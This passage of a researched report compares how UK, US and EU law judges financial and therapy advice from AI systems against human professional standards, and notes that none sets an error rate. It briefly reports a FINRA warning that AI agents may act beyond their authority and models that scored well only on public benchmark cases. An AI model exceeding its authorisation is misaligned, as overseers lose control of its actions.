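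Levy and Perl illustrate their method with a limit from aviation, one failure per billion hours. They suggest calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error in an average. For a failure rate of one in a billion and 99% confidence, the formula gives more than two billion billion samples, so testing alone could never show that a system meets such a limit. A limit of one in 1,000 is realistic for advice, but passing the test would certify the system only for the kinds of questions tested.

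Levy and Perl would also require a new test after every major update. If three experts mark each of 2,995 answers, each update would require almost 9,000 judgements. Reusing questions would avoid the work of writing new ones, but developers could train their models on any that became public. Wu and colleagues therefore keep some of their cases private. When they trained two models on the public cases, both scored almost perfectly on those but much worse on the private ones.

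## What standard do the law and regulators apply now?

Courts and regulators mostly judge advice one case at a time, using three kinds of rule. None of the main British, American or EU rules on financial advice or therapy sets a maximum error rate.

| Kind of rule | Examples | What a court or regulator checks | How an accurate chatbot could still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a professional | Negligence | Whether a competent professional could have given this advice | By giving careless advice in this one case |
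| Duties about process and outcome | Suitability, best interest | Whether the firm knew enough about the client and had good reasons | By not asking about the client's debts |
| Licences and bans | Authorisation by the FCA, Illinois's AI therapy law | Whether this person or company may offer the service at all | By offering it without permission |

An adviser's overall record therefore counts for less in court than in research. Suppose an adviser serves 99 clients well and gives the hundredth careless advice that loses £20,000. That client can claim the £20,000, and the adviser's success with the other 99 is no defence. Another adviser could lose money for all 100 clients and owe nothing, if each recommendation was reasonable when the adviser made it.

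### The competent professional

In England, the baseline for professional negligence comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the treatment as proper, and courts have since applied the test to other professions. A below-average adviser can meet this standard, and an average one can fail it if most of the profession is careless.

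Members of a profession can share a bad habit, though, as the Canadian advisers did when they bought expensive active funds for their clients and themselves. Under *Bolam* alone, such advisers could defend themselves by showing that other advisers did the same, but English courts have limited that defence. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that a judge can reject a common practice that has no logical basis. In *O'Hare v Coutts* (2016), the High Court decided that an adviser must explain what a reasonable client would want to know about an investment's risks, even if other advisers usually explain less.

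Before applying any of this to a chatbot, a court would have to decide whether the company behind it owed the user a duty of care. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), a bank gave a careless reference about a customer's finances but escaped liability because it had disclaimed responsibility. A chatbot company could try the same defence, but British consumer law requires such disclaimers to be fair, so it might not work against an ordinary user.

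### Britain's Consumer Duty

British financial firms have more specific duties than negligence law imposes. Their personal recommendations must be suitable, and since 2023 they have also had to follow the Consumer Duty, which Mills describes as a requirement to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Products must meet customers' needs and offer fair value, and firms must communicate so that customers can make informed decisions. A firm doesn't break the Duty merely because an investor who understood the risks lost money.

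These duties stay with the firm when software gives the advice. The FCA plans no extra regulations for AI and relies on its existing rules. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the FCA reminded firms in November 2026 that the business and its senior managers remain responsible when the firm uses AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

Mills found that the Duty is fairly easy to apply when AI helps a person decide, but harder when AI acts alone. An agent that manages a customer's savings might make thousands of small decisions a year. The customer's agreement at the start may not amount to informed consent to all of them, and the customer could lose money before noticing a problem.

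### Why general-purpose chatbots fall outside the rules

A company needs the FCA's permission only if it carries out certain activities "by way of business", which means continuously and for commercial purposes. The Treasury lists these activities, and lawyers call the boundary of that list the regulatory perimeter. Mills notes that, in principle, the FCA can regulate a listed activity whether a bank, a technology firm or a dentist carries it out.

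Regulated advice is a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances. Guidance gives information or narrows the options without recommending one to that person. A web page about how workplace pensions work is guidance, while telling a 52-year-old worker to keep hers because of her health and savings is advice. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that a third category, targeted support, came into force in April 2026. It lets a regulated firm make a suggestion to a group of customers with similar characteristics. For example, a pension provider could suggest smaller withdrawals to all customers of about the same age who are emptying their pension pots quickly.

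ChatGPT can give the worker a more personal answer than that, but the FCA doesn't regulate it. The FCA says in *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* that this is because general-purpose tools respond to all kinds of prompts and aren't set up to help people with financial advice. A tool that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice would probably need permission.

This explanation depends on what the tool is for, not on what it tells the user, so it fits awkwardly with rules based on activities. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026) disputes the FCA's view that chatbot users are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett's law firm tested this view by asking several widely available AI models for financial advice. Mills accepts that chatbots operate outside the perimeter but asked the FCA to have lawyers examine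 how the "by way of business" test applies to them. The legal position is therefore less settled than the FCA's public statements suggest.

Users bear the consequences of acting on financial advice from AI. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms for free, has said that "advice" from AI platforms is outside its remit, according to Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026).

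### What young investors think the rules are

Many users don't know this. On 24 July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or might buy some within a year.

| Belief or attitude | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI can give inaccurate information | 73% |
| They trust AI tools | 56% |
| AI-generated financial information is regulated (wrong) | 44% |
| It is fine to make an investment decision based only on AI | 38% |
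| They would get official compensation if AI advice went wrong (wrong) | 32% |

Given the sample size, the 44% could be off by about four percentage points in either direction through chance alone. The survey covers young people interested in investing, so it doesn't show what older savers or people in debt believe.

Some press reports give a figure of 40% instead. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) traces that figure to a different question in an April survey of 5,026 consumers, about investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. Only 40% correctly answered that there was no formal route to recourse.

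### The Mills Review and the FCA's response

The Mills Review, published on 6 July 2026, made seven recommendations. The first, and the most important for chatbots, was that the FCA should review general-purpose LLMs outside its regulatory perimeter within three to six months, so by early January 2027. The review would examine how people use these tools for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, what harm results, and whether the tools give their makers an unfair advantage. The FCA would then either clarify its guidance, ask the government to move the perimeter, or leave things as they are.

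Mills suggested that the FCA seek new powers in the longer term, including direct powers under consumer and competition law. The other recommendations cover coordination between regulators, adapting the rules as AI becomes more autonomous, more testing of AI in the FCA's AI Lab, common standards for AI agents, AI tools for the FCA's own supervision, and the free public-interest service described earlier. None of the seven sets an error rate or a human baseline.

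The FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, Jessica Rusu, gave its response in a speech on 19 October, saying it was building six of the seven recommendations into its current work. The FCA also published examples of good and poor practice on matters such as testing results across different groups of customers, but these introduce no new requirements. In *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*, Grice (2026) reports that Rusu criticised firms for building tools that meet no defined need, exclude vulnerable customers or do less than promised.

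Rusu asked AI companies to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to general-purpose chatbots but gave no deadline. Three days later Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not push for new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). The FCA's position is compatible with the first recommendation, because Mills had said that guidance alone could make the boundary clearer, but it is harder to reconcile with the suggestion that the FCA should seek new powers.

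Disclaimers may have little effect. In the experiment with two index funds, investors followed the bank's chatbot about as often whether or not they knew that its owner had a bonus at stake. Most young investors already know that AI makes mistakes, but about a third would learn something new from a warning that nobody will compensate them.

The FCA may be firmer with AI agents. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA's November guidance said some agents may need authorisation when they launch and others may come under regulation as they develop. The FCA is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investments. A chatbot that recommends a fund could therefore remain unregulated until it can also buy the fund.

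### Do chatbots have an unfair advantage?

Regulated firms told Mills that they can't give customers the kind of personal support that unregulated AI platforms offer. If a regulated firm's AI adviser and a general-purpose chatbot give a saver the same personal recommendation, the law treats the two very differently.

| | Regulated firm's AI adviser | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Must make sure the recommendation is suitable | Yes | No |
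| Must follow the Consumer Duty | Yes | No |
| Has senior managers who answer to the FCA | Yes | No |
| Customer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service | Yes | No |
| Must follow general consumer law | Yes | Yes |

The firms are right about the duties. They have a commercial interest in the complaint, but the FCA's account of its remit supports it. The last row is also less reassuring than it looks. A 2025 Law Commission report, cited by Mills, found that consumer law's effectiveness in AI cases depends on the context.

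There is less evidence that the difference has lost the firms much business. Mills did not find technology companies trying to make financial services a core part of their business, and most people who use a chatbot for money questions had no adviser before. Firms can also do things a chatbot can't, such as provide the regulated advice British law requires before a large defined benefit pension transfer. The firms could lose more business if AI companies earn more from paid placement and referrals. A chatbot that earned a fee each time a user opened a recommended account would be in much the same business as a commission-based adviser.

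The firms' duties should also help them attract customers, because many people would prefer advice that comes with a right to complain. But a saver who wrongly believes that ChatGPT is regulated has no reason to pay extra for that protection, so the saver can end up without it and the firm can lose a customer.

Regulators could remove the difference by giving chatbots more duties or firms fewer. If chatbots had to meet the full suitability rules, their makers might stop them from answering money questions, and people who have no adviser would get less help. Mills is open to giving firms fewer duties. If AI becomes more capable and makes fewer errors, the FCA could let firms use it to give more tailored support than targeted support now allows. This comes close to a performance test for AI advice, but Mills doesn't say how few errors would be enough.

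### The United States

American law holds investment advisers and brokers to different standards. Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. This combines a duty of care, which includes giving advice in the client's best interest, with a duty of loyalty, which forbids advisers to put their own interests first. Brokers, who typically earn commission on what they sell, must instead follow Regulation Best Interest, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019. When brokers recommend an investment to a retail customer, they must disclose the important facts, take reasonable care, deal with conflicts of interest and have procedures for complying with the rule.

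When it adopted the regulation, the SEC said that it would judge a recommendation by what the broker knew at the time, not with hindsight, and that brokers don't have to find the single best product. The test is therefore whether the recommendation was sound when the broker made it.

FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, told firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024) that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology, whether a firm builds the tool or buys it. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA suggested that firms test these tools for accuracy, log prompts and answers, and have people check the output, but it did not specify how accurate a tool must be. It also warned that AI agents might act beyond their authority or make decisions that are hard to trace.

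In 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule that would have made firms eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the software they use to guide investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Its examination priorities for the 2026 financial year included checking whether firms describe their AI truthfully and whether automated advice fits each investor's profile. In its best-known penalties in this area, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 in 2024 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI.

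General-purpose chatbots are a difficult case in America too. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people who are paid to advise others about securities, but it exempts genuine publishers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exemption to newsletters that gave every reader the same advice. The exemption fits a chatbot poorly because a chatbot tailors its answers to the user. But its maker sells access to a general tool rather than investment advice in particular.

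### The European Union

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms to assess suitability before giving investment advice. They must ask about the client's knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, aims and tolerance for risk. The detailed rules add that using an automated system doesn't reduce the firm's responsibility. A robo-adviser that relied on stated risk tolerance and ignored the client's finances would break the rules, even if its portfolios performed well.

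In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, issued a statement on AI in retail investment services. It told firms that their management is responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The statement also covered employees' use of tools such as ChatGPT without their managers' approval. It listed invented answers, biased data and excessive reliance on AI among the risks but set no limit on any of them.

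The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires systems it classes as high-risk to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and developers must state what that level is. The Act gives no figure. Its high-risk list includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness or prices their life insurance, but not software that gives investment advice.

### Bans on AI therapy

Some American states have restricted AI therapy regardless of how well it works. Illinois passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may offer therapy there, and they may not let AI make treatment decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. They can still use it for tasks such as scheduling and, with the client's consent, keeping notes. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

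Under this law, a chatbot that outperformed every therapist in Illinois still could not offer therapy. But the Act exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and a person can probably still tell ChatGPT about a painful row with her sister. The Act may therefore block a specialised tool such as Therabot, which did better than a waiting list in a randomised trial, while leaving people free to use general chatbots that have not been tested that way. The FCA's boundary has a similar effect on financial advice.

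Other states chose different rules.

| State law | In force from | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah, House Bill 452 | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, with limits on advertising and the use of personal data |
| Nevada, Assembly Bill 406 | July 2025 | Companies may not claim that their AI can provide mental health care |
| California, Assembly Bill 489 | January 2026 | AI may not imply that its advice comes from a licensed health professional |
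| California, Senate Bill 243 | January 2026 | Companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who mention suicide |

Utah's law also comes close to setting a human baseline. It offers companies a legal defence if they adopt and follow a written safety policy. Under that policy, they must test that the chatbot poses no greater risk to users than therapy with a licensed therapist would. This standard is relative, and the comparison is demanding because most people who use such a chatbot are not choosing between it and a therapist. The test would also be hard to do, because the trials so far are too small to compare rare harms.

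### What the AI companies' terms say

AI companies put much of the responsibility on users through their terms. In its October 2025 usage policies, OpenAI forbids using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. It also tells users in its terms not to treat answers as a substitute for professional advice. Google gives a similar warning about medical, mental health, legal and financial advice in its generative AI terms.

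Under Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025, businesses that use its models to give the public advice in areas such as law, health care and finance must have a qualified professional review the output and must disclose that they use AI.

These terms don't stop chatbots from giving financial advice. ChatGPT told Which? how to invest a £25,000 ISA allowance that doesn't exist. If a company's terms tell people not to rely on financial advice that its product readily gives, the terms are better evidence of how the company wants to limit its liability than of how people use the product.

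### Careful and competent drivers

British law uses the careful and competent human driver as the baseline for self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles that applies this baseline and also aims to make Britain's roads safer with the vehicles than without them.

The first test compares the car with a good driver, and the second compares the whole road system with what would have happened otherwise. Robotaxis that drew passengers away from buses could pass the first and fail the second.

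The wording of the first test follows an older rule. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, someone commits careless driving if they drive below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. Parliament could therefore apply to machines a standard that courts already applied to people. Negligence law offers a similar starting point for advice, the standard of a competent professional, but neither the FCA nor the SEC has turned it into a test that an AI system must pass before release.

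The Act also requires a company to take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. With a general-purpose chatbot, most of the responsibility stays with the user.

Even this Act sets no numerical standard. It leaves ministers to decide how to measure a careful and competent driver, and they can at least start from crash records and a national driving test. A regulator that wanted a similar standard for pension advice would have to start from case reviews like the one after the British Steel pension transfers, which reached no judgment on many transfers.
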